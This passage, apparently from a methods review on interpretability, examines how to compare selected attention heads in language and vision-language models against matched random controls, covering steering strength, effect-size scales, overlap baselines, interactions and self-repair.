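On a test with conflicting instructions, three models followed the system prompt in 4.3% to 17.8% of cases without steering and in 70.2% to 92.0% with V-Steer. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised the rate to at most 31.7%. The edit therefore works, but testing whether the choice of heads matters requires making the same edit in other heads. Editing a random half of the selected heads would test whether the method needs all of them, and editing only unselected heads would test whether it needs the selected ones in particular.

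V-Steer's selection of heads depends on the prompt, so a random control must use the same number of heads as V-Steer for each prompt. In a model with grouped-query attention, the experimenter should also draw whole groups at random, because the heads in a group share the edited values.

### Twelve selected sets that steer no better than random ones

Kadir and Sonntag steered each of their twelve sets of 100 heads towards one photograph in a grid of four and measured the effect with CERS. A score of 1 means the answer always follows the steering, and 0 means that on average it doesn't. The table gives each selected set's score and the average of its 20 layer-matched random sets.

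| Query used for ranking | Attention read from | Comics: selected | Comics: random | Photographs: selected | Photographs: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last prompt token | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Position | Answer tokens | 0.033 | −0.079 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Position | Question tokens | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
| Object | Last prompt token | −0.303 | 0.303 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
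| Object | Answer tokens | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.102 | 0.084 |
| Object | Question tokens | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.148 | 0.147 |

Nine of the selected sets scored above their random average, but in every case at least two of the 20 random sets did as well or better. The rank p-values range from 0.14 to 1.0. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and the best of them steered far better than any selected set. The sets chosen with object queries and the last prompt token made the model less likely to pick the photograph the heads were pointing at.

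Using more random sets didn't change the outcome. Kadir and Sonntag compared each selected set with 100 layer-matched random sets on a separate collection of 120 grids, and the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.99.

They also tested the gaze score's recipe on 14 pointing tasks, which they built from existing benchmarks and laid out as grids of four. They steered only the top 20 heads and compared them with one layer-matched random set. Three tasks had flaws that could give the answer away. On the other 11, the selected heads scored 0.139 and the random heads 0.102, or 73% as much. The interval for the 0.037 difference, 0.025 to 0.049, accounts for variation between test items but not between random draws.

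The 73% may well be specific to that random set of heads. Kadir and Sonntag ran all 14 tasks on eight other models, again with one random set per model, and those sets scored between −0.080 and 0.003. The selected heads scored between 0.058 and 0.161 on six of the models and almost zero on the other two. Random heads therefore don't generally produce most of the selected heads' effect on these tasks.

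On images and questions unlike those used for ranking, the four question-token sets in Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.092 to 0.288, while the random sets, one for each, scored −0.141 to 0.009. In InternVL3.5-14B, six selected sets scored 0.205 to 0.379, and the highest of their random sets scored 0.135. These results are encouraging, but they rely on single random draws from a wide distribution, so they can't overturn the comparisons with 20 and 100 draws.

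### Why the same heads pass one test and fail the other

Kadir and Sonntag chose heads on comics with the gaze score's recipe. Their heads should be nearly the same as Gandikota and Bau's, because their code returned the same 100 heads as an independent version of the score. These heads steered descriptions on 83.1% of trials but scored −0.003 on the photograph grids. A different random baseline therefore couldn't explain most of the conflict, because the selected heads themselves hardly steer at all on the grids.

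The number of draws explains little of it for the same reason. Gandikota and Bau drew only one random set per condition, but their random scores stayed low across eight set sizes, which suggests that scores for random sets of this kind vary much less in their test. The choice of pool mattered more, since drawing from below-median heads raised the random score to 38.6%.

Kadir and Sonntag also changed the image layout, ranking heads on rows of six panels and testing them on grids of four. However, Das found that heads ranked on a horizontal row in Qwen2-VL also steered a vertical stack, on 59.2% of trials compared with 32.5% for one band-matched random set. Heads ranked on the vertical stack did no better, at 52.5%. Gandikota and Bau's heads also worked on ordinary photographs. So a change of layout alone doesn't normally stop the heads from steering.

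Steering success can depend heavily on how the model receives the image. Gandikota and Bau report that gaze heads fail in Bunny-3B, with a success rate of 8.3%. Das used their comic panels and steered Bunny with the same score. This succeeded on 40.8% of trials when the panels formed a grid and 38.3% when they formed a strip, against 22.5% and 4.2% for single random sets. When Das cropped the strip to its centre, which removes four of the six panels, the rate fell from 38.3% to 15.8%. Gandikota and Bau prevented such cropping for several other models, but they don't list Bunny among them. Steering can't succeed if the target panel never reaches the model, but this doesn't prove that cropping caused their result.

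The most promising explanation involves how the model has to answer. In Gandikota and Bau's test and in Das's, the model describes something freely. In Kadir and Sonntag's test, it must recognise what the photograph shows, find the matching option and produce its letter. Having a single correct answer doesn't explain the difference, because the selected heads still did no better than random ones on the 120 separate grids, where all four options were correct and steering only had to shift the model's choice among them.

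The letter test therefore depends more on how the model reads the prompt's text. A bias of 10,000 stops the steered heads from reading that text, while a weaker bias would only partly stop them.

### Where the extra attention comes from

Suppose a head puts a share $t$ of its attention on the target, $o$ on the competing regions and $r$ on everything else, such as the prompt's text. After steering with strength $\beta$, the target's share is

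$$t' = \frac{t\,e^{\beta}}{t\,e^{\beta} + o\,e^{-\beta} + r}$$

For the example head in the first section (5% on the target, 25% on the competitors), at a strength of 2, about 77% of the target's gain comes from the competitors. At a strength of 5, their share falls to 29%, and the rest comes from $r$.

Das measured this for the 100 selected heads in Ultravox, over 20 recordings and six targets. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token, which carries no information about the input and is called an attention sink. The table shows where the target's extra attention came from.

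| Bias | Other speakers | Prompt text | Attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.1% | 17.9% together with the sink | |
| 5 | 17.3% | 41.6% | 41.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.9% | 36.8% | 56.3% |

Steering succeeded on 98.7% of trials at a bias of 5 and on 99.0% at 10,000, so raising the bias beyond 5 gains almost nothing. At a bias of 2, it is accurate to say that the method moves attention from the other speakers to the chosen one. This is not accurate at the strength where steering works best, because at 5 more than four fifths of the target's new attention already comes from the prompt and the sink.

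With an extremely strong bias, the target receives all the attention, so the other speakers' part of the gain is $o/(o+r)$. The 6.9% in the table therefore suggests that the selected heads originally gave the other speakers only about 7% of the attention that didn't go to the target.

Taking attention from the sink could itself change the model's output. A head may attend to the sink to keep its own output small when it has nothing useful to contribute, and moving that attention elsewhere would make the head's output larger. Das suggests testing this by biasing only the sink and leaving the speakers' segments alone, but has not run the experiment. The result wouldn't affect the ranking, which Das computed on the unedited model.

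V-Steer avoids this side effect because doubling one token's value doubles that token's contribution and leaves every other token's contribution in the head unchanged.

### Running the controls at several strengths

In a small pilot, Kadir and Sonntag steered four of their head sets with weaker biases, using 200 test items and five layer-matched random sets each. The table gives CERS for the selected sets, with the random average at a bias of 3. The last column repeats the scores from the main test, which used 400 items.

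| Ranking | Bias 3: random average | Bias 3 | Bias 10 | Bias 100 | Bias 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object query, question tokens, comics | −0.103 | 0.869 | 0.317 | 0.266 | 0.173 |
| Object query, question tokens, photographs | 0.204 | 0.789 | 0.396 | 0.273 | 0.148 |
| Position query, last token, comics | −0.134 | 0.308 | 0.092 | 0.042 | −0.003 |
| Position query, last token, photographs | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.159 |

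At a bias of 3, the first three sets beat all five of their random sets, and the first two, which also mattered most in the masking test, steered very well. As the bias grew, the scores of the first three sets fell and the random sets spread further apart. With only five random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, so the pilot doesn't establish that the selected heads are special at weak strength. Still, a drop from 0.869 to 0.173 makes it hard to conclude from the results at 10,000 alone whether these heads can steer.

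Strength alone doesn't explain the conflict between the studies, because a strong bias did no harm in the description tests. Gandikota and Bau's results at five strengths were:

| Bias | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 79.8% | 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 76.8% | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 83.1% | 14.6% |

A strong bias thus seems to harm steering when the model chooses a letter but not when it describes a picture. The loss of attention to text could explain this. When Kadir and Sonntag masked the text from one of the head sets in the pilot (the object-query, question-token set ranked on photographs), the probability of the right answer fell by 0.645 on a question that the model could solve from the text. A bias of 10,000 has much the same effect on the heads' access to text. Losing the text would do less harm to a description, which doesn't require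 matching a picture to lettered options. One could test this explanation by moving attention only between regions of the image while keeping each head's share of attention to text constant.

Comparing heads at a single weak strength has a different problem, because the same bias shifts some heads' attention much more than others'. Kadir and Sonntag's selected heads put roughly 20% of their attention on the image, and their layer-matched random heads about 5%. If each head spreads this evenly over four photographs, the target gets 5% in a selected head and 1.25% in a random one. By the formula above, a bias of 3 would raise those shares to 55% and 21%. To reach half, the selected head needs a bias of about 2.8 and the random head about 4.3. At a bias of 10,000, both heads put all their attention on the target.

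Part of the selected heads' lead at a bias of 3 may therefore come from how much attention moved rather than from what the heads do with it. Das found a related difference in Ultravox. For each head, Das took the smallest group of tokens that held 80% of the head's attention before steering. At a bias of 5, this group lost at least a tenth of its attention in 75.8% of cases for the selected heads and 54.7% for one layer-matched random set. By a bias of 10, the two figures had converged.

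The best comparison is therefore to steer the selected set and the same random sets at several strengths, including some between 1 and 10. Gandikota and Bau tested no strength in that range, although Das's selected heads reached their full effect by 5 and Kadir and Sonntag got their best scores at 3. Das reports steering accuracy at a bias of 5 only for the selected heads, so we don't know whether random heads in Ultravox need a stronger bias to reach their best score.

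It also helps to record the target's average share of attention at each strength and to plot steering success against that share. If the selected heads still steer better when the random heads give the target as much attention, their advantage can't come from the bias shifting their attention more.

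## Comparing effect sizes between two head sets

Researchers often compare the effects of two head sets, or compare two models by how much the effect of selected heads exceeds that of their random controls. The result can depend on the scale used, differences in the sets' size and depth, and how many heads the sets share.

### Four ways to state a difference

Let $E_S$ be the selected set's effect, $\bar E_C$ the average effect of its random control sets, $s_C$ the standard deviation of the control effects, and $E_{\max}$ the largest effect the task allows. An experimenter can then report:

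- the raw difference, $E_S - \bar E_C$
- the ratio, $E_S / \bar E_C$
- the share of the attainable effect, $(E_S - \bar E_C)/(E_{\max} - \bar E_C)$
- the distance in control standard deviations, $(E_S - \bar E_C)/s_C$

The four scales can rank two head sets differently. One example is the two sets of selected heads that were outside the text-only model's top 100, with 34 heads on Qwen2-Audio and 26 on SALMONN. Das compared each set with five layer-matched random sets. The table gives each set's lead over its random sets on all four scales, with a success rate of 1 as the largest possible effect.

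| | Qwen2-Audio, 34 heads | SALMONN, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 0.275 | 0.592 |
| Random average | 0.148 | 0.168 |
| Raw difference | 0.127 | 0.424 |
| Ratio | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Share of the attainable effect | 15% | 51% |
| Control standard deviations | 11.8 | 2.6 |

SALMONN's heads have the larger lead on the first three scales, but when the lead is measured in control standard deviations, Qwen2-Audio's is more than four times SALMONN's. The five random scores on Qwen2-Audio are so close together that even a modest lead equals many standard deviations. This scale therefore measures how unusual the selected heads are among random ones. The raw difference, which favours SALMONN, is more useful for finding heads that control the output.

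The lead of 11.8 control standard deviations is also weaker evidence than it looks. A standard deviation estimated from five scores is imprecise. If random scores follow a normal distribution, the true distance could be from about 4 to 20 standard deviations. The control standard deviation also leaves out the noise in the selected heads' own score. Over 120 independent trials, a score of 0.275 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the lead of 0.127 is only about three standard errors.

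### Near-zero controls and scores near a limit

Ratios become unstable when random heads have almost no effect. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a certain shape. They copied in the outputs of 16 heads from a run with a different image and question. In 85.9% of cases, the model answered with the letter at the target location from the other run. Copying random heads' outputs from the same layers produced this answer in at most 0.1% of cases.

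The ratio is at least 859, but the random-head success rate of 0.1% represents a single success in at most 1,000 test cases. A second success with random heads would have halved the ratio but left the raw difference at about 86 points. In several of the paper's other experiments, the random-head rate was 0.0%, so the ratio is undefined.

A ratio also depends on whether it compares successes or failures. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked 16 selected heads from attending to the text, and the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases. When they blocked random heads instead, it kept its answer in 99.8% of cases, about 13 times as often. If every answer was right beforehand, blocking the selected heads lowered accuracy by 92.2 points and blocking random heads lowered it by 0.2, a ratio of 461.

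Scores near a limit cause the opposite problem by compressing differences. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a model's weights to estimate which heads can pass information to each other, then grouped the heads into communities. In GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo-125M, one community contained all five of the strongest induction heads. Wang mean-ablated that community and measured how much of the model's in-context copying this destroyed, with copying defined as how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears.

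Ablating the community removed 94.7% of this gain in GPT-2 small, while ablating layer-matched random sets typically removed 2% to 3%. In GPT-Neo-125M, the figures were 101.3% and 97.1%. Both ablations in GPT-Neo removed practically all of the gain, so the difference of about 4 points may understate how much more important the community is than other heads. Comparing smaller sets would be more informative. Ablating just the five induction heads removed 63.7% of the gain, which leaves room for random sets of five to remove either more or less.

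Reporting the share of the attainable effect partly corrects for such compression, but it requires a defensible maximum. In Wang's experiment, 100% isn't a hard limit, because a damaged model can predict the repeated block worse than the first one. In Das's steering results on Qwen2-Audio, the 66 heads shared with the text model scored 0.975, and random sets of 66 from the same 100 selected heads averaged 0.936. The difference of 0.039 is 61% of the possible improvement over the random sets if the maximum is 1, but 83% if the maximum is 0.983, the score of all 100 heads.

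Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, which removes some of the compression there but also stretches the noise. With 120 trials, going from 117 successes to 118 raises the log-odds by 0.41, about as much as going from 60 successes to 72.

### Sets of different sizes

A larger head set usually steers better, regardless of its other properties. When Das steered Ultravox with its 25, 50 and 100 most selective heads, the success rates were 0.283, 0.692 and 0.983. These rates may be slightly high because Das measured them on recordings also used to rank the heads, but they still show that a set of 29 heads can't be compared directly with one of 71.

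Dividing by the number of heads doesn't make sets of different sizes comparable, because the effect doesn't grow linearly with the number of heads. Without steering, Ultravox describes the chosen speaker on about 0.080 of trials. From that baseline, the first 25 heads add about 0.008 each, the next 25 add 0.016 each, and the last 50 add 0.006 each. A set could look twice as effective per head only because its size falls on the steepest part of the curve.

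Adding heads can make an intervention less effective. When Gandikota and colleagues copied only the heads' queries, performance got worse beyond eight heads. For each intervention, they tested 1, 2, 4 and so on up to at least 128 heads on separate validation images. They then used the smallest number that succeeded in 80% of cases, or the best number if none did.

The rule chose 32 heads that read the letter from the image. Copying their queries redirected the answer in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100 gaze heads from Gandikota and Bau's earlier study. The smaller set may have done better because its heads were the ones with the largest effects on this letter task, while the earlier study ranked heads by their attention to comic panels. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ranking heads by their effects is generally better than ranking them by attention.

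Set size also matters in Das's test of whether being shared with the text-only model makes heads better at steering, because each set of 100 selected heads splits into a large shared part and a small unshared part. The table gives both parts' scores, along with averages over three random sets of the same size drawn from the same 100 heads.

| Model | Shared heads | Random, same size | Unshared heads | Random, same size |
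|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.975 (66 heads) | 0.936 | 0.275 (34 heads) | 0.644 |
| Ultravox | 0.950 (71 heads) | 0.917 | 0.383 (29 heads) | 0.444 |
| SALMONN | 0.775 (74 heads) | 0.864 | 0.592 (26 heads) | 0.511 |

On Ultravox, the shared heads lead the unshared ones by 0.567. Random sets of 71 heads also lead random sets of 29 by 0.473, so set size, rather than sharing, accounts for most of the gap. On Qwen2-Audio, size accounts for 0.292 of a 0.700 gap. On SALMONN, the gap expected from size is 0.353, but the shared heads lead by only 0.183.

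After this correction, sharing appears to help on Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox and to hurt on SALMONN, but the evidence is weak in all three models. Any 71 of Ultravox's hundred heads include at least 42 shared ones, and sets this large steer so well that their effects can differ only slightly.

The contrast is wider with the smaller sets. The clearest result is on Qwen2-Audio, where the unshared heads scored 0.275 and the three random sets scored 0.358, 0.683 and 0.892. But if the unshared heads were no different from random ones, they would still score below all three random sets a quarter of the time.

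A better test would draw random sets of 29 heads only from Ultravox's 71 shared heads, so that each set is the same size as the unshared one. At least 19 such draws, matched on layer as far as possible, could make the comparison much clearer.

Das's random sets instead show that the selected sets of 100 heads can each lose about a third of their heads and still steer well, largely regardless of which third is missing. The nine random sets that contained about two thirds of a selected set scored between 0.792 and 0.975.

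### Sets at different depths

The largest gap between Das's two rankings is on Ultravox, where ranking by selectivity gives 0.990 and ranking by mass gives 0.017. This gap is also the hardest to interpret, because the two head sets lie about 17 layers apart. Ranking by mass may pick poor heads, or it may be that no set of a hundred heads in the low layers could steer the model.

Random sets matched to each ranking's layers would divide the gap into three parts:

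$$E_{\text{sel}} - E_{\text{mass}} = (E_{\text{sel}} - \bar C_{\text{high}}) + (\bar C_{\text{high}} - \bar C_{\text{low}}) + (\bar C_{\text{low}} - E_{\text{mass}})$$

Here $\bar C_{\text{high}}$ is the average score of random sets at the selectivity ranking's depth, and $\bar C_{\text{low}}$ is the average at the mass ranking's depth. Das measured $\bar C_{\text{high}}$ as 0.250, so the first part is 0.740. The selectivity ranking therefore finds much better heads than a random draw from the same layers. The other two parts add up to 0.233, but separating them requires random sets from the low layers. The mass-ranked heads would be no worse than random heads from the same layers if those sets also scored about 0.02, but unusually poor if they scored 0.25.

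Even then, we wouldn't know how well ranking by mass works in the higher layers. To find out, an experimenter could take the highest-mass heads from each layer, matching the number of heads per layer in the selectivity-ranked set. The two sets would then have the same distribution across layers, and any remaining difference in effect size would come from how each score ranks heads within a layer.

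Depth is a less likely explanation in the other two audio models, where the mass-ranked heads have average layers of 23.2 and 20.8. Most of these heads (98 on Qwen2-Audio and 73 on SALMONN) are within the range of layers that the selectivity-ranked heads span. The selectivity ranking led by 0.336 on Qwen2-Audio and 0.100 on SALMONN. These gaps are much smaller than the one on Ultravox, but they are better evidence about the scores themselves.

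### How many heads two sets share

Experimenters also compare head sets by counting the heads they have in common. To see how many to expect by chance, suppose that set $B$ has $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$ and that the experimenter draws $a_\ell$ of the layer's $H_\ell$ heads at random. Each head of $B$ in that layer has a probability of $a_\ell/H_\ell$ of being in the draw. Adding these probabilities over all heads of $B$ gives the expected overlap:

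$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell\, b_\ell}{H_\ell}$$

If the draw ignores layers, the expected overlap of two sets of $K$ heads in a model with $N$ heads is $K^2/N$. For 100 heads out of 1,024, this is 9.8. The two formulas agree when the heads are spread evenly over all layers. If both sets instead spread their 100 heads evenly over the same 16 of 32 layers, each of those layers contains 6.25 heads per set, and the expected overlap doubles:

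$$16 \times \frac{6.25^2}{32} \approx 19.5$$

Das's simulations gave similar average overlaps when comparing the audio models' selected heads with those of the text-only models: 24.5 for Qwen2-Audio, 19.9 for Ultravox and 19.5 for SALMONN. The actual overlaps were 66, 71 and 74, far above the simulations' 95th percentiles of 30, 26 and 25. The overlaps therefore exceed chance under either baseline, but the naive baseline exaggerates the difference. For SALMONN, which has 1,600 heads, the overlap is about 12 times the naive expectation of 6.25 but less than four times the layer-matched one.

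The largest overlap one can expect is also below 100, because rankings contain noise. Chance gives an overlap of 20 and repeating Ultravox's audio ranking gives 94, so an overlap of 71 is about 69% of the way from chance to the expected maximum.

Depth can also make an overlap misleadingly small. The mass and selectivity rankings share 69 of 100 heads on Qwen2-Audio and 37 on SALMONN, but only 4 on Ultravox, fewer than the naive formula predicts. The two Ultravox rankings differ mostly in which layers their heads are in. Only 16 of the mass-ranked heads are in layers that contain any selectivity-ranked heads, so the overlap could not have been more than 16.

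Sheng and Fu's tied scores show how much such counts can depend on the comparison rule. They compared a normal transformer with one whose training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both sets. Two lists of ten heads with $m$ in common have an index of $m/(20-m)$.

On one group of test cases, when a fixed rule broke ties, the lists had an average index of 0.666, or about eight shared heads. With random tie-breaking, the index was 0.028, or about half a shared head. The fixed rule took tied heads in the program's numbering order, so it tended to favour the same heads in both models.

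A high index can also be close to chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit from the same model more than once, the extracted groups of connections had an index of 0.78 to 0.80. Random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 because each contained so many of the possible groups.

The selected parts can still matter when overlap is low. With another scoring method that produced no ties at the cutoff, the two models' top ten heads overlapped no more than expected by chance. Yet ablating the highest-scoring weights did more damage than ablating matched random ones in 16 of 18 tests. Sheng and Fu therefore recommend reporting the selection threshold, the tie-breaking rule, the random baseline and the kind of component compared. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether two models share a circuit or only seem to.

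### Why the effects of heads do not add up

If heads acted independently, one could compare two sets by adding up the effects of their members. To test this for sets $A$ and $B$ with no heads in common, an experimenter can compute their interaction:

$$I(A,B) = E(A \cup B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

The table gives the percentage of in-context copying that Wang eliminated by separately ablating the five strongest induction heads, the rest of their community, and the whole community. The last column gives the interaction in percentage points.

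| Model | Five induction heads | Rest of the community | Whole community | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | −62.9 |

In an ablation experiment, the interaction is positive if either group can compensate for the loss of the other, because the model fails only when it loses both. It is negative if the model needs both groups in sequence, because removing either one breaks the process. Induction heads rely on earlier heads that attend to the previous token, so some negative interaction is plausible here. A limit on the total damage also lowers the interaction, which probably explains much of the figure for GPT-Neo.

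The same heads can look redundant or not depending on how one divides them. Wang also split GPT-2 small's community into the five induction heads, one previous-token head and the other 24, and reports that ablating all three parts together destroyed far more than the sum of ablating each separately. Since ablating the induction heads alone destroyed 60.8 points, the separate effects of the other two parts must add up to less than 34, yet ablating those two together destroyed 72.9%.

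In a steering experiment, two sets of heads have a negative interaction when steering both raises the success rate by less than the sum of their separate gains. This happens when either set can redirect some of the same answers. Steering Das's shared heads raised Ultravox's success rate by 0.870 from an unsteered rate of 0.080, while steering the unshared heads raised it by 0.303 and steering all hundred raised it by 0.910.

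The effects of removing individual heads may not add up even if the heads don't interact. Suppose the right one of two answers leads by 4 logits, giving it a probability of 0.982, and each of four heads contributes 1 logit of that lead. Removing one head lowers the probability by 0.03, but removing all four lowers it by 0.48, about four times the sum of the separate losses. The effects add up exactly on the logit scale. Computing the interaction on both scales would show whether it comes from the heads or from the measure.

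*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a study of a small transformer, found that removing any single induction head reduced accuracy by at most 1%. But when only one head at a time was left working, the heads differed clearly in how useful they were. Together they contributed more than the task required, so the others could make up for the loss of any one.

### Self-repair

Another reason is self-repair, in which later parts of the model offset some of the damage from an ablation, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small's naming task. This makes an ablated head look less important than its direct contribution would suggest.

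Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these later parts don't switch on in response to damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed roughly a straight line:

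$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal in the normal model and stops when the signal is removed. Suppose some heads contribute $10\lambda$ to the right answer and a counterweight contributes $1 - 3\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the heads are ablated. The total is 8 in the normal model and 1 after ablation, so ablation lowers it by 7, although the heads contributed 10.

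Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small's naming task followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The proportion of counterweights may not generalize, since Ahmad and colleagues picked components that write words related to truth or falsehood. They also measured only single-token answers.

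Their analysis raises another problem for comparing head sets because the same ablation can remove different amounts of signal. Suppose a component's value is 4 for true statements and 6 for false ones. The midpoint, 5, carries no information about the answer. Setting the value to zero moves it far past 4, which exaggerates the signal for "true" instead of removing it. If another component's values are −1 and 1, setting them to zero removes the signal exactly. The two effects can't be compared as if both components had lost the same thing.

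Self-repair also changes as more heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that ablated ten heads one after another. These heads retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more of them were removed, backup heads compensated more, and heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. By the tenth ablation this suppression was almost gone, so reducing it further could offset little additional loss. The effect of ablating a head may therefore depend on how many others have already been removed.

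Where researchers measure the effect matters for the same reason. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines heads that help a model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. On average across layers, ablating these heads in early layers did more damage than ablating baseline heads, but by the final layers the two effects were indistinguishable.

Ablation can also understate how much a set of heads matters, because the model may have a second route to the answer that doesn't depend on them. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped their 32 image-reading heads from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases. This fell to 2.6% when they also blocked the tokens between the shape's name and the answer. When the 32 heads were almost the only part of the model that had access to the image, the model answered correctly in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8%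 for random heads.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found that many different head sets can be enough for the same task. They gave each head in four Llama models an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), then trained the gates with ten random seeds to preserve performance while shutting off unneeded heads. On grammar tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads counted as helpful in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% did in all ten. Whether a head was important depended largely on which other heads were still active.

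## What beating or tying with random heads shows

A selected set that beats matched random heads has a larger effect than comparable heads. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for example that the model uses these heads specifically for one task or that the heads perform a certain computation. Each of those conclusions needs its own comparison.

### Five claims of increasing strength

| Claim about the selected heads | What to compare |
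|---|---|
| Intervening on them changes the output | The model with and without the intervention |
| They have a larger effect than comparable heads | Selected heads and matched random heads |
| Their effect is specific to the task | The effect on this task and on other tasks |
| The model needs them in normal running | Normal outputs and realistic replacements |
| They perform a named computation | Prompts that share the computation and prompts that don't |

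Beating a matched random control directly supports only the claim that the selected heads have a larger effect than comparable heads. Random heads can also provide a baseline for stronger claims. For example, if the selected heads affect one task more than another, making the same comparison with random heads shows how large a difference to expect by chance.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, recommends giving each step of an argument a control matched to that step's rival explanation. If a few components account for most of an effect, the rival explanation is that they matter for everything, so the control should be components of the same kind, in the same layers and with the same general importance. For heads, an experimenter could measure general importance by how much ablating each head harms unrelated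 tasks. Matching on this too is stricter than matching by layer alone, because the model may depend on one head far more than on another in the same layer.

The effect of ablating the selected heads also has to differ from that of ablating random ones in the right direction. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), the effect of ablating one group of heads in the OLMoE model was 5.64 standard deviations from the average for random ablations, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions. As the paper notes, the model can't be relying on such heads for those inputs. They may still do something systematic, such as suppressing a likely continuation. A one-sided rank p-value would have been close to 1 here, but the distance reported without its sign would have looked like strong evidence that the model relied on these heads.

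### Specific to the task

Huang tested specificity by also ablating the heads selected for copying while the model did additions. For each head set, Huang subtracted the fall in log-probability on the additions from the fall on the copying task. For the five heads selected in GPT-2 small, the difference was 0.139 nats. The fall on copying was 0.412 nats, so the fall on the additions must have been about 0.27 nats, two thirds as large. Of 1,000 random sets, 77 had at least as large a difference, which gives a p-value of 0.078.

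In Huang's larger repeat, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. Huang therefore claims that the selected heads in GPT-2 small have a larger effect than matched heads, but not that the effect is task-specific. In DistilGPT2, the effect looked task-specific, since ablating the selected heads worsened performance by 0.586 nats on copying and only about 0.09 on the additions. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large a difference.

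The GPT-2 result is hard to interpret because the other task was addition, which neither model can do. Ablating the selected heads lowered the typical probability of the right word in copying from 44% to 29%, and of the right sum in addition only from about 0.06% to 0.04%. Measured in probability rather than log-probability, nearly all the damage was to copying. A second task that the model performs about as well as copying would remove this ambiguity. The random sets were also drawn from all layers, although four of the five selected heads are in the first two. Matching the random sets by layer would need no further model runs.

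Components selected for another task are a stricter control than random ones. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five models. They scored all components on 1,000 examples per task and kept those that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. For most tasks, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and blocks. But ablating the other tasks' circuits lowered accuracy nearly as much. On average, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits with one scoring method, and 5.4 points more with another.

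The circuits had similar effects because they were largely the same. With the method that gave the smaller gap, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, so circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 feed-forward blocks and three heads, so sets containing only heads may behave differently.

Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's. Ablating the unshared components of the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, ablating the unshared components harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the circuit's original task, or more. Anyone with a selected set of heads could run a similar check by ranking heads for an unrelated task in the same way and ablating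 the top-ranked ones too.

### Ruling out general damage

A selected set may beat random heads because it contains heads the model needs for almost everything. Kadir and Sonntag tested this by comparing their most necessary set, the 100 heads ranked by attention from the question tokens on photographs, with five sets built to cause general damage. The table gives each set's necessity score, measured by hiding the image from its heads. The last column gives the fall in the probability of the right answer when they hid the text instead, on a question the model could answer from the text.

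| Head set | Heads | Necessity score | Loss when text is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 100 | 0.125 | 0.645 |
| Attention sinks (most attention on the first token) | 100 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| Most attention on text | 100 | 0.005 | 0.415 |
| Three whole layers | 96 | −0.001 | 0.232 |
| Random | 200 | 0.020 | 0.718 |
| Random | 400 | 0.025 | 0.776 |

None of the damage sets had a necessity score close to that of the selected heads, even with four times as many heads. Four of the sets caused serious damage when their heads lost access to the text. The set of attention-sink heads did not, so its low necessity score adds little to the comparison.

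However, hiding the text caused that damage, whereas the necessity score comes from hiding the image. Most heads rarely attend to the image, so the low scores mostly show that hiding it has little effect on most heads. The 100 heads that attend most to the image are a more demanding comparison, and they also scored about zero.

Kadir and Sonntag also hid an irrelevant photograph from the selected heads while the model answered the text question. The probability of the right answer changed by less than 0.00001, compared with a fall of 0.112 when the question was about the photograph. This difference supports a claim about what the heads take from the image. But the fall of 0.645 without the text means that the model also depends on these heads to read words, so calling them "visual heads" would go too far.

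### Needed when the model runs normally

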